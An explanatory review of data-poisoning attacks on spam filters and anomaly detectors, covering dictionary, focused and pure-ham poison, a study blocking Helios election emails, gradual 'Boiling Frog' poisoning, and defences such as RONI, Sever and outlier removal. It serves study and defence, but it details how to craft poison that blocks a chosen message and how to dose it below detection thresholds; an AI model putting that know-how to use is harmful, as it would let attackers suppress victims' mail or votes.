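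The filters also respond differently to the same words. SpamBayes only registers whether an email contains a word, so 101 dictionary emails give each of 90,000 words 101 new appearances in spam. An attacker limited to 290-word emails would need about 32,000 of them to match that, even if no email repeated a word. This rough estimate is of the same order as the 20,000 in the other experiment.

Other filters count every occurrence of a word. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) reports that POPFile, an open-source filter of the same period, applied the probability for "Viagra" ten times if the word appeared ten times. A dictionary email works poorly as poison against such a filter because the word probabilities in the spam model must add up to one, and the email spreads its tokens evenly over common and rare words.

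Suppose that dictionary emails restricted to the multinomial filter's 19,080 words supply 76 per cent of the spam pool's tokens. A rare word that makes up 2 in 100,000 ham tokens and 2 in a million spam tokens favours ham by 10 to 1 before the attack and spam by 2 to 1 afterwards, as the attacker intended. But a common word that makes up 5 in 1,000 ham tokens and 1 in 1,000 spam tokens goes from favouring ham by 5 to 1 to favouring it by about 18 to 1, because the attack reduces the word's share of spam tokens.

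The dictionary email is therefore well suited to attacking SpamBayes, and the pure-ham email to attacking a filter that counts tokens. Neither the 1 per cent nor the 20,000 is a general threshold for poisoning naive Bayes.

### Blocking one expected message

Attackers need far less text if they want to stop only one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. The attacker guesses which words the email will contain, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and staff, and sends spam containing those words.

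The researchers simulated the guessing by picking a ham email at random as the target and letting the attacker guess each of its words with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30 per cent of the words changed the label of 60 per cent of the targets.

An attacker with only partial knowledge can still be effective because the attack emails make the words they contain much more spam-like and the words the attacker missed only slightly less so. The missed words become less spam-like because each attack email without them lowers the share of spam in which they appear, but adding 300 attack emails to 2,500 real spam emails reduces that share by only about a tenth.

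Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack on mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with attack emails making up 1 per cent. When the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, the filter still labelled 78 per cent of the targets as ham. That share fell to 30 per cent when the attacker guessed three tenths of the words and 5.8 per cent when they guessed half, and in both cases the filter labelled most of the targets as unsure. It labelled most targets as spam only when the attacker guessed nearly all the words, with 79 per cent labelled spam at nine tenths of the words and 86 per cent at all of them.

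Accounts of the original experiment disagree on how strong the attack was. For 100 attack emails against a mailbox of 5,000, when the attacker guessed half of the words, Nelson and colleagues put the misclassification rate at 32 per cent. Barreno, writing in the same year, put it at nearly 100 per cent. Nelson and colleagues also describe 300 emails as 16 per cent of the original training mail, although 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000. The results from the smaller mailboxes fit the higher rate much better, because an even smaller percentage of attack emails kept 94 per cent of the targets there from being labelled ham.

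### Hiding the invitation to vote

A message is easiest to target if the attacker knows its wording in advance, as with email generated from a template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (2017), Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to block emails from Helios, an online voting system that associations use to elect their boards. Helios emails each voter a link, a voter ID and a password. Someone who never sees that email can't vote, and Helios takes no further action when voters don't take part. Its cryptographic checks let voters verify that it counted their votes correctly, but they don't help people who couldn't vote.

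The target filter was Bogofilter, which learns almost the same way as SpamBayes and differs mainly in how it splits emails into tokens. The researchers trained it on Enron mail mixed with spam. They wrote 50 attack emails by alternating words from genuine Helios messages with typical spam words such as "payment" and "wholesale". Each was 115 words long, the average length of a real Helios email. After feeding the filter each attack email, they had it score 12 genuine messages from four invented elections.

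The spam scores of the genuine messages climbed steeply after only a few attack emails. In some cases, fewer than 50 attack emails pushed genuine election mail above Bogofilter's default spam threshold of 99 per cent, even when the filter had trained on the full Enron collection, although the size of the clean training set affected how well the attack worked. The 50 attack emails together contained 5,750 words, about a sixteenth of one Usenet dictionary email.

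Jonker and colleagues wanted to find out whether the attack was feasible, so they favored the attacker by assuming that the victim marks every attack email as spam, that the attacker's guess at the template is close, and that nobody tells voters to check their spam folders. The first assumption is unnecessary if Bogofilter's auto-update is on, because the filter then trains on its own decisions. Putting the election address on a list of approved senders is a simple defense, because the list overrides the word scores.

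The researchers also point out that large mail providers train shared filters on what their users report as spam. An attacker could open an account with such a provider, send the poison there and report it as spam. The provider's other users might then lose their election mail. The researchers did not test this on Gmail because real elections use Helios and they could not have undone the damage.

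### Other classifiers, other poison

In later experiments on the TREC 2005 corpus, Li and colleagues needed fewer poison emails than Miller and colleagues did. They labelled real ham emails as spam and added them to a training set of about 8,700 ham and 8,800 spam emails. They tested three classifiers that learn to separate the classes directly, without building a word distribution for each class.

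| Ham emails added to the spam | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | LSTM neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| 3,000 | 82.2% | 84.4% | 88.5% |
| 6,000 | 75.0% | 74.9% | 80.3% |

The first thousand emails, about a tenth of the resulting spam pool, lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by more than six percentage points. Naive Bayes may resist this kind of poison better than more modern classifiers do, but the difference in results could also come from the poison. Li and colleagues used genuine emails, in which words occur in their natural combinations, while Miller and colleagues drew each word independently. Neither experiment tested both kinds of classifier on both kinds of poison, so the cause of the difference remains open.

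An attacker who calculates which training examples do the most damage can succeed with much less poison. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attacked a classifier trained on 30 per cent of Spambase, a standard set of 4,601 emails, each described by numbers such as word frequencies. Poison equal to 5 per cent of the training set, or 69 examples, lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Four times as much poison increased the loss only to about 27 points.

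This result does not apply to ham-like attack emails. Costa and colleagues let the attacker set every feature to any value within its permitted range, so some of the examples may not match any email a person could write. Half of the examples were also labelled "ham", a label the attacker here can't obtain. An attacker who can change labels can also pursue a different goal, because flipping the labels of existing training emails can make a naive Bayes filter let more spam through.

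### A hundred common words in every spam email

Stern, Mason and Shepherd's *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Dalhousie University, 2004) describes the earliest of these experiments. It tested the effect of spammers routinely adding common English words to their ordinary spam, without sending separate attack emails. The words are normally added to get a message past the filter, but they also become training data once the user marks the message as spam.

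They used ling-spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, and a list of the 1,000 most common words in English. They added two randomly chosen words to the subject line and 100 to the body of every spam email, in both the training and test data. Their naive Bayes filter recorded whether words were present and used Laplace smoothing.

Precision, the proportion of emails labelled spam that are spam, fell from 84.7 to 67.1 per cent, while the share of spam the filter caught rose from 99.6 to 100 per cent. These figures imply that the number of legitimate emails it blocked rose from roughly 87 to 235, or from about 4 to 10 per cent of all legitimate emails. In a second version of the filter, which discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5 to 84.5 per cent.

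This is a mild result, considering that every spam email contained poison. The 1,000 words account for 43 per cent of all word occurrences in the collection, but each one padded only about a tenth of the spam. Names, technical terms and other rarer words, which often identify legitimate mail best, kept their old scores. A dictionary attack includes those words too, and because they are rare, a few dozen appearances in spam are enough to make them indicate spam instead.

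Stern and colleagues expected filters already in use to withstand the padding for a long time, because these filters base their estimates on a large amount of clean mail. They considered new filters that had never received clean training data vulnerable. They did not test this difference, but it follows from the arithmetic of token shares, because the same number of poisoned emails makes up a larger part of a smaller training set.

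They also doubted that spammers would pad their messages this way. The padding harms the filter only if most of the large senders take part, and a sender who leaves it out gets more mail delivered than the rest, which they compared to the prisoner's dilemma. In his 2008 post, Mason, one of the study's three authors, wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. But this reasoning does not apply to focused attacks. Someone who wants to keep a rival's bid or an election notice out of a particular inbox does not need other spammers to cooperate.

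## What can a defender do when the attack comes at retraining?

At retraining, the defender has a working filter, a stock of mail believed to be clean, and a new batch that is still separate from both. The defender can therefore test a new email before accepting it. To do this, the defender trains one filter with the email and one without it, then compares them on mail whose correct labels are known. Nelson and colleagues built a defence on this comparison, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It is a form of sanitisation, which means finding and removing suspected poison before training.

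In their first test, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the clean mail, about half of them ham, and measured how many more mistakes the filter made after also training on the email in question. They repeated this five times with new draws. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly labelled ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two figures separated the groups perfectly. A loss of 4.4 out of about 25 is large for a harmless email, and it happened because one email added to a training set of 20 makes up nearly 5 per cent of the total.

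### How RONI tests an email

Barreno and colleagues refined the procedure in 2010. The defender starts with trusted mail and a set of candidate emails, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside a random sample of the trusted mail as a calibration set.
2. From the remaining trusted mail, draw several pairs of sets, each with a training set and a quiz set.
3. For each pair, train a "before" filter on the training set and an "after" filter on the same set plus the candidate.
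4. Run both filters on the quiz set, count the ham and the spam that each labels correctly, and average the two changes over all pairs.
5. Put every email in the calibration set through the same test, to learn how much change harmless emails cause.
6. Reject the candidate if its change for either ham or spam lies more than three standard deviations below the median change in the calibration set.

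The trusted mail in the experiments was a mailbox of about 1,000 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, half of them spam. The calibration set held 25 ham and 25 spam emails. The researchers drew three pairs of training and quiz sets from the remaining 950 messages, with 100 messages in each set.

RONI first screened 1,000 clean candidate emails and wrongly rejected 2.8 per cent of the ham and 3.1 per cent of the spam. If the changes these emails caused in the filter followed a bell curve, at most about one email in 370 would fall three standard deviations below the mean on one or both measures. The actual rate was about ten times that, so a few clean emails evidently disturb a small filter far more than the rest do.

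Losing those emails did little harm. When trained only on the emails RONI accepted, the filter labelled 95 per cent of ham correctly, down from 97 per cent, and 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall because they were discarding useful data. They suggest that training on some genuine emails makes the filter less accurate, perhaps because those emails happen to share features with attack emails.

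### What it catches and what it misses

RONI rejected every dictionary email, whether its words came from Aspell, Usenet or the simulated "optimal" attack. Each email changed the error rates by more than five standard deviations, so the result did not depend on the exact cut-off. With these emails removed, the filter performed the same as when RONI screened clean mail.

The small training sets help the defender because one email is about 1 per cent of a trial filter's mail, but only about 0.1 per cent of the mail in a filter trained on the whole mailbox. The scoring rule of SpamBayes explains the size of the effect. With the smoothing settings of the earlier example, a single dictionary email raises the score of every listed word that was new to the trial filter from 0.5, which SpamBayes ignores, to 0.75, which counts as evidence of spam. A listed word that had occurred in one ham email and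 no spam goes from 0.25 to about 0.5, so it stops counting as evidence of ham. A filter trained on only 100 emails has seen few of the words in the quiz set, and the dictionary email turns most of the others into evidence of spam.

A focused attack email changes scores in the same way, but only for the words of one expected message. The quiz emails share that message's common words, such as "please" and "meeting", but the scores of these words hardly change because they are based on many emails. The quiz emails seldom contain the product names and surnames that identify the target, so nearly all the damage is to the target message, which is not in the quiz set. When the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, RONI rejected 7 per cent of the attack emails, about twice its error rate on ordinary spam. When the attacker knew every word, RONI rejected 25 per cent.

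| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets labelled ham, no defence | Targets labelled ham, with RONI | Targets labelled spam, no defence | Targets labelled spam, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

RONI therefore saved about a fifth of the targets from a well-informed attacker. It seems to have done so by rejecting nearly all of the attack emails for each of those targets, since removing a random quarter of about ten emails would have left enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knows the whole message can put the same words into every attack email, and emails with the same words tend to be accepted or rejected together.

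A defender who knows which messages matter most could add examples of them to the quiz set. For example, an association that runs its elections by email could include last year's voting invitations. The experiments did not include this defense, and it would protect only messages the defender thought of in advance.

RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold, in an implementation that ran on one processor and trained whole filters repeatedly. Naive Bayes can avoid much of that work, because a filter can add or remove an email by adding or subtracting its counts. But the quiz emails must still be classified for each candidate, so with three quiz sets of 100 emails, a week's batch of 10,000 candidates requires three million classifications. Whether the defence is worth the extra computation depends on the defender's resources and on how likely an attack is, and Barreno and colleagues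 left the question open.

### Moving the thresholds instead

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps all the mail and changes the scores at which SpamBayes labels an email ham or spam. Their reasoning was that a dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so the ham may still rank below the spam even when both have moved. The defender trains a filter on half of the training mail, scores the other half and sets new thresholds from the result. For a possible threshold t, the method computes

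g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t).

g is the share of spam among all the emails on the wrong side of t. The researchers put the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. They also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which gave a narrower "unsure" range.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled ham as spam in the dictionary attacks, and labelled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it also labelled almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the mail, so the user would have to sort the spam by hand. Unlike RONI, this method needs no trusted mail, and it does not use what the defender knows at retraining.

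### Many emails that are harmless one at a time

RONI catches dictionary emails easily because each one does so much damage. The pure-ham attack of Miller and colleagues instead used some 20,000 emails of ordinary length, each of which did little damage. Barreno and colleagues did not test RONI on such emails, but the four-word filter used earlier shows how it can fail on them.

Suppose RONI's trial version trains on 50 ham and 50 spam emails of equal length, and the candidate is a pure-ham attack email with exactly the average mix of ham words. Adding the candidate lowers the score of the email "meeting report free" from +2.67 to +2.39. That email still reaches the inbox, and so does every other three-word email that reached it before. RONI counts changed labels, so it measures no harm. The next attack email gets the same result, because RONI compares each candidate with the trusted mail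 alone, not with the candidates it has already accepted.

If the defender then trains on 50 of these emails together, the share of three-word ham emails that the filter blocks rises from 2.8 to 27.1 per cent. With equal priors, the first label changes only when the defender adds the eighth attack email to the 50 real ones. A real filter has thousands of words, and some quiz emails would be close to its threshold, so a single attack email would sometimes change a label. However, its effect would have to stand out from the changes that ordinary spam causes, and the effect of an email of ordinary length may not.

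The defender could measure the change in scores instead of the change in labels. This would show the drop from +2.67 to +2.39, but ordinary spam also shifts scores, so the defender would again need a cut-off to separate attacks from ordinary spam.

The defender can also test emails in groups. Retraining allows the defender to train a trial filter on the entire batch and compare it with the old filter on trusted ham. If the trial filter blocks much more of the ham, the defender can discard the batch and keep the old filter. This catches poisoned emails that do their damage collectively, and unlike many other defences, it works even if the whole batch is poison. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, so they are a poor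 fit for models that learn from one batch after another.

A defender who rejects a batch loses all the real spam in it. Splitting the batch by sending address or by day would reduce the loss if the attack emails cluster together. If the attacker spreads them over many addresses and days, every group contains both attack emails and spam the filter should learn.

### New spam that looks like an attack

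Filters need retraining because spam changes, but Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that RONI can interfere with this. It may reject a new kind of spam that a user has labeled correctly if the message differs from all the earlier spam and resembles some of the ham. They say the effect is hard to quantify and do not know whether it matters in practice.

A fraudster might send false invoices in the style of a firm's real suppliers. The emails contain words common in ham, such as "invoice", "delivery" and "account", and the users label them spam, so training on them will raise the spam scores of words that the real suppliers use. A poisoner's emails have the same effect. The fraudster wants money and would prefer that the filter never learned from the emails, whereas the poisoner wants it to learn as much as possible, but a filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart.

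A strict cut-off therefore delays the filter in learning to recognise the false invoices, while a lenient one lets more poison through. RONI rejected 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam in the experiment, but those candidates came from the same collection as the trusted mail, so we can't tell from this figure how serious the problem is. Testing that would require trusted mail from one period and candidates from a later one, including kinds of spam that didn't exist in the first.

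Other evidence can help tell the two apart. The fraudster's email has to contain a link, an attachment or bank account details, while a poisoner's need not. A person who reads a few of the rejected emails would often see the difference at once, particularly if the words are in random order. Reading emails is slow, but RONI reduces the number that anyone has to read.

### Poison in small weekly doses

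All these checks compare new mail with trusted mail. If accepted emails join the trusted mail each week, an attacker can try to change the trusted mail that later emails are compared with.

The best-known experiments on this concern network traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that learns the main patterns of normal traffic in a large network and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. It identifies the patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The attacker plans to flood one route through the network and prepares by adding irregular extra traffic along it while the detector is learning. The detector then treats large swings on that route as normal.

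The detector missed 4 per cent of the floods when it was trained on clean data from Abilene, a backbone network. After a single week of poisoning that raised traffic on the route's links by 10 per cent on average, it missed 24 per cent. The researchers then spread the poisoning over several weeks and increased it gradually, a method they named Boiling Frog. When the poisoning increased by 5 per cent each week, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

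These attacks worked even though the defender sanitised the data. Huang and colleagues describe a set-up in which each week's detector removed everything it recognised as abnormal, and the next week's detector trained on what was left. But each detector had learned from the previous week's poisoned traffic, so it let a little more through. They compared schedules in which the poison grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. The faster schedules succeeded within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks and were harder to notice.

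The extra traffic had to pass as normal to get into this detector's training data, whereas ham-like attack emails get into a spam filter's training data because the system labels them spam. If the filter is undefended, the attacker has no reason to spread the emails out and can send them all in the first week. Smaller doses become useful when the defender checks each batch.

Suppose an organisation trains only on the latest week's mail, and its check lets the attack's token share ρ grow by 15 per cent a week. An attacker who starts at ρ = 0.05 passes 0.5 after 17 weekly increases. Each increase may be too small for the check to detect. With 50 ham emails in the quiz set, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy amounts to half an email.

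Keeping all the old mail slows the attacker down. If the organisation already has 50 weeks of clean spam and the attacker then supplies half of the spam tokens in every new week, ρ reaches 0.25 after 25 weeks, whereas it reaches 0.5 after the first week if the organisation trains only on the latest week. Huang and colleagues report a much stronger effect for a detector that treats everything outside a sphere around the average of past data as abnormal. When that detector keeps all its past data, the number of examples the attacker must control grows exponentially with how far they want to move the sphere. Old mail protects naive Bayes less, because the number of attack tokens needed for a given ρ is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the number of clean ones, so doubling the clean spam only doubles the number of attack tokens needed.

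A large archive also makes the filter slow to adapt to genuine changes. Huang and colleagues described retraining models safely as an open problem in 2011.

### Keeping the reference in place

A defender can keep the reference mail from changing by setting aside the original clean mail and testing every later filter on it. Emails accepted since then cannot alter the test. However, the original mail becomes outdated. After two years, it will not mention the firm's new customers, so poison aimed at their names will affect the test results as little as a focused attack does.

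The attacker considered here cannot get mail labelled ham, so the defender can renew the ham in the quiz set more safely than the spam. Recent ham is also the best material for detecting blocked ham, which is the main harm to look for. But if the filter labels its own mail, the ham it wrongly blocks goes into the spam pool, and the quiz set receives only the ham that the filter still accepts. Measured accuracy would then stay high while users lost more and more mail.

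Users do not reliably correct the filter's mistakes. Huang and colleagues observe that people notice an attack email in their normal mail and may then train the filter on it, but are less likely to notice a legitimate message that the filter has hidden. Corrections therefore tend to add to the spam training data. A defender could offset this by checking a random sample of each week's blocked mail.

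Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to anomaly detection, similarly advises operators to freeze updates when the data drift abnormally and to have an analyst approve any large shift in what the model treats as normal. Its examples of when to raise an alert are a change of more than 20 per cent in a key feature and drift that is faster than in the past. Such a rule would stop a sudden flood of ham-like email. An attacker who stays below 20 per cent a week could still cause a large change over many weeks, unless the defender also measures the total change since some fixed date.

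Defenders can also keep old filters in service. Barreno and colleagues discuss a method from game theory in which several classifiers, called experts, each predict a label, and a combined classifier weights their predictions by past performance. For some versions of this method, theorists have proved that the combined classifier's average loss approaches that of the best single expert over time, even if an adversary chooses the data. If last year's filter is one of the experts and the latest update is poisoned, the weight will shift back towards the old filter as the new one's errors are discovered. But the method needs the true labels afterwards, so it too depends on somebody finding the blocked ham.

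Another approach is to make the learning method itself less sensitive to unusual data. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) did this for the traffic detector by replacing ordinary PCA with a version that measures spread by the median deviation, which a few extreme values barely change. According to Huang and colleagues, this substantially reduced the effect of the poison. A pure-ham attack gives such methods fewer unusual values to discount, because its word counts are typical of ham and its emails are of normal length.

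### Newer research on repeated poisoning

Since 2025, researchers have studied attackers who act repeatedly as a separate problem, mostly for models other than spam filters. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches a model learn and chooses each poisoned example in response. Earlier work had shown that such attackers can do more damage than those who must prepare all their poisoned examples in advance. Bose and colleagues compute a certificate, an upper limit on the average damage that any attacker who adapts in this way can do in the long run.

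One of their examples is a model that estimates an average by taking a small step towards each new data point:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new data point.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how quickly old data lose influence on the model. A spam filter that gradually discounts old mail could update its word frequencies in the same way. If a fraction ε of the data points are poison and the attacker always sends the same one, the estimate settles on average at (1 − ε) times the clean value plus ε times the poisoned one. The naive Bayes filter learns the same blend, with ρ in place of ε. With a smaller η, the estimate takes longer to shift, but the eventual shift is just as large.

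The defences in this framework are regularisation, which pulls the estimate towards a default, and added random noise. The defender uses the certificate to choose how much of either to apply, trading some accuracy on clean data for a lower cap on the damage. Bose and colleagues derived certificates for estimating averages and for two-class linear classifiers, and left other learning methods to future work.

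*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how often they strike and how much they can change each time. An attack is "frequent" if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to the total number of rounds, and "bounded" if the amount of poison per poisoned round grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. Someone who sends the same amount of ham-like email every week mounts a frequent, bounded attack. If that amount kept growing by a fixed percentage each week, the attack would eventually become unbounded.

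Research on this subject is still at an early stage. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey from March 2025, lists the gradual injection of poison over many learning cycles among the directions for future research. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests attacks on models that learn continuously from the traffic of internet-connected devices, describes the security of such automated learning systems as little studied. It also cites an earlier survey's observation that systems fed by live data are especially vulnerable because they have no offline checkpoint at which to validate the data. A mail filter that learns from each email as it arrives has the same weakness, because its operator has no separate batch of new mail to test before training. Holding the mail for a week and training on it all at once would allow that test, but the filter would respond more slowly to new spam.

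### Is retraining the cure or the way in?

Some early literature recommends frequent retraining as a defence against manipulation. Graham-Cumming wrote in a 2006 review of the evidence that retraining had been effective against all the attack types in one set of experiments, even when the retraining data had been poisoned. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues described an attack in which the attacker's emails reach the filter through periodic retraining. The two positions are compatible because they concern different attacks.

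In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied spammers who add innocent words to their spam to get it delivered. They trained their filters, one of which was naive Bayes, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. A spammer who could send test messages to the naive Bayes filter and see which ones got through could get half of the blocked spam delivered by adding 29 words, but finding those words took about 62,000 test messages. A cruder search took about 3,100 test messages, but the spammer then had to add 59 words to get the same result.

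For the retraining experiment, Lowd and Meek took 5,000 newer messages and added good words to the spam among them, one word at a time, until each one got past the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they left the email as it was. They then retrained the filter on the old data plus this new batch, including the batch several times to give it extra weight, and tested the filter on another 5,000 messages.

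| | Blocked spam lost to the attack, original naive Bayes filter | Blocked spam lost to the attack, retrained naive Bayes filter |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the cruder search | 62.5% | none (0.02% more blocked) |
| Words from the longer search | 87.2% | none (1.4% more blocked) |

The second filter in the study, a maximum entropy classifier, let through nearly all the padded spam before retraining and recovered just as well afterward. Lowd and Meek called these results preliminary. They tried retraining only against word lists found with test messages, so Graham-Cumming's "all the attack types" is broader than what the experiment tested.

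Graham-Cumming's remark about poisoned retraining data should be read narrowly, because his retraining result concerns attempts to get spam delivered. He called these type I attacks, and he called attempts to make the filter block good mail type II. The padded emails were spam and were labeled "spam", so they correctly taught the filter that the added words had become common in spam. A good-word spammer depends on those words counting as ham, so each retraining makes them less useful to the spammer. A poisoner wants exactly this change in the word scores.

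Retraining against good words thus does what a poisoning attack does, but on a much smaller scale. Lowd and Meek drew the added words from lists of 1,000, and their filter had nearly 290,000 features, so retraining left most of the evidence for ham untouched. Their batch also contained new legitimate mail, which kept up the ham counts of everyday words. A dictionary attack, by contrast, covers about 90,000 words and adds no ham.

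The researchers reported how retraining affected the blocking of spam, but not of ham. Elsewhere in the study, they compared filters by setting each one's threshold so that it blocked 10 per cent of ham. If they did the same after retraining, serious damage to the ham scores would have made the filter block less spam, which did not happen. If they kept the old threshold, the retrained filter may have blocked more ham without the results showing it.

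Defenses against one attack can also make the filter more vulnerable to the other. Against good words, Lowd and Meek want the filter to retrain faster than spammers can find new words and to give recent mail extra weight. Both measures increase the share of training tokens that come from a poisoner's latest emails. RONI has the reverse problem, because spam padded with many innocent words resembles a weak dictionary email. A strict version of RONI may therefore reject the emails from which the filter should learn that those words are no longer innocent.

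Graham-Cumming reports that Stern and colleagues proposed a measure that works against both attacks. The filter moves a word's score towards 0.5 if an outsider could easily guess that the user's mail contains it. The word then can't help spam reach the inbox or, after poisoning, cause good mail to be filtered out. The filter gives up the evidence in common words and relies more on words that an attacker is unlikely to know. To counter a dictionary attack, it would have to give up much of its evidence, because a list of 90,000 words includes nearly everything in the user's mail except names and private jargon.

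## Why is poison in the first training set harder to defend against?

Most defences at retraining compare new mail with something the defender already trusts, such as last month's filter or a stock of clean mail. In initial training, the attack emails are already in the archive when the defender starts, so the defender has no filter trained before they arrived.

| What the defender has | Retraining scenario | Initial-training scenario |
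|---|---|---|
| An earlier clean model | Yes, the filter built from H and S | No |
| A marked suspect batch | Yes, the new batch B | No, any email in the spam pool P may be an attack email |
| A trusted test set | Yes, ham and spam held back from H and S | Ham only, and only if the ham is clean |
| Knowledge that an attack exists | No, but a drop in accuracy after the update is a warning | No, and there is no earlier accuracy to compare with |

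If the first filter an organisation builds blocks a tenth of its ham, the organisation may conclude that naive Bayes is not very good rather than suspect poisoning. Cleaning the archive just in case can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested a defence that replaces a training email's label with the most common label among the ten emails most similar to it. When they applied it to spam data with no poison, the accuracy of a support vector machine fell from 95.2 to 90.0 per cent.

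### The argument from RONI

Miller and colleagues explain the difficulty by asking what would happen to RONI, the defence that rejects an email if training on it makes a trial filter less accurate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. RONI needs a base of clean mail to train its trial filters and a clean quiz set to test them on.
2. At initial training, all the mail labelled spam comes from the same suspect pool, so the defender has neither.
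3. The defender would have to guess which emails in the pool are attack emails, train on the rest and see how well that works.
4. The number of possible guesses is far too large to try them all.

The fourth step is easy to check. If the defender knew that exactly 100 of 1,000 emails were attack emails, there would be about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose the 100. If the number of attack emails is unknown, the defender has to consider every subset, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, the spam pool with 20,000 attack emails held 27,977 emails in total, so its number of subsets has more than 8,400 digits.

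A defender could still run RONI on the suspect pool, but the four-word filter from the earlier sections shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of the spam pool is pure-ham poison, so half of the "spam" in RONI's training and quiz sets is poison too. With a clean base of 50 ham and 50 spam emails, adding one attack email lowered the score of "meeting report free" by 0.28. With the half-poisoned base, adding one lowers the score by less than 0.02, because the filter has already been trained on 25 emails like it.

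The quiz set also misleads the defender, because it contains attack emails labelled "spam". A sound filter recognises nearly all of them as ham-like and delivers them, and RONI counts each delivery as a mistake. With three-word emails and equal priors, the sound filter gets only 50 per cent of the quiz "spam" right, while the poisoned filter gets 63.5 per cent. Adding a real spam email to the training set makes the filter slightly more like the sound one, which lowers its measured performance on spam. RONI may therefore reject the real spam and accept the poison.

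### Searching without trying every subset

The number of subsets is weaker evidence of difficulty than Miller and colleagues suggest. There are too many subsets to try them all, but many problems with enormous numbers of possible answers are easy. Any computer can sort 1,000 numbers almost instantly, even though there are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to order them, because it doesn't try every ordering. The defence that Miller and colleagues propose, which fits two word distributions to the spam pool, doesn't try every subset either.

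*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that found poison in email without a clean reference. It first trains a classifier on all the data, including the poison. It then calculates each training example's gradient, which is the direction and size of its pull on the model's parameters. To do real damage, poisoned examples must have large gradients that point in a consistent direction. The method therefore finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest along it, and trains again. It repeats this until no examples stand out.

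On spam data from the Enron collection with 1 per cent poison, the resulting classifier had an error rate of 7.4 per cent. Other outlier-removal methods gave error rates between 13.4 and 20.5 per cent, and a classifier trained on clean data had a rate of 3 per cent. The procedure does not use a list of subsets. Li and colleagues could not run it on their TREC 2005 data because the matrix of gradients, with about 20,000 rows and 60,000 columns, required too much computation. They also point out that the defender has to choose what fraction of the data to remove, and nobody knows the right fraction at initial training.

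Because a data set has too many possible splits to search them all, another approach is to replace the yes-or-no choice for each example with a weight that can change gradually. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, look for the split that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. They reason that poison differs from clean data, so a model trained on the clean part should predict the poisoned part badly. Each example's weight represents how likely it is to belong to one part, and the method adjusts the weights step by step. On image data, it picked out subsets that were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks.

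The defender's main obstacle is the lack of spam known to be clean, which more computing power can't supply. If a tenth of a large spam pool is poison, a random draw of 100 emails contains no poison about once in 38,000 tries. A computer can easily train 38,000 small naive Bayes filters, but without clean spam to test them on, the defender can't tell which one is sound.

### A standard that moves with the poison

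A defender without a clean reference can use the pool itself to estimate what a typical spam email looks like, then discard emails that are far from typical. But the pool includes the attack emails, so they influence the estimate.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters. They trained support vector machines to tell two kinds of images apart, for instance handwritten ones and sevens, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data and of the defence. To remove outliers, the defender discarded every image that was too far from the centre (the average) of its class, and every image that was too far from that centre when measured along the line joining the two class centres.

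Researchers compared an "oracle" defender, who knows the true centres of the clean classes, with a realistic one, who calculates the centres from the poisoned data. The attacker added poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data.

| Error of the classifier | Ones and sevens | Dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 1% | 1% |
| True centres, worst attack found | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| True centres, calculated upper bound | 7% | 10% |
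| Centres calculated from the poisoned data | 40% | 22% |

(The upper bounds are approximate. They assume that new images resemble the training images and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data.)

The attack that reached 40 per cent put almost all its poison in one place. This pulled the centre of one class towards the poison and rotated the line joining the two centres, so the second check measured distance along the wrong line. The attacker could then place images far outside the region that the check would have allowed if it had used the true centres.

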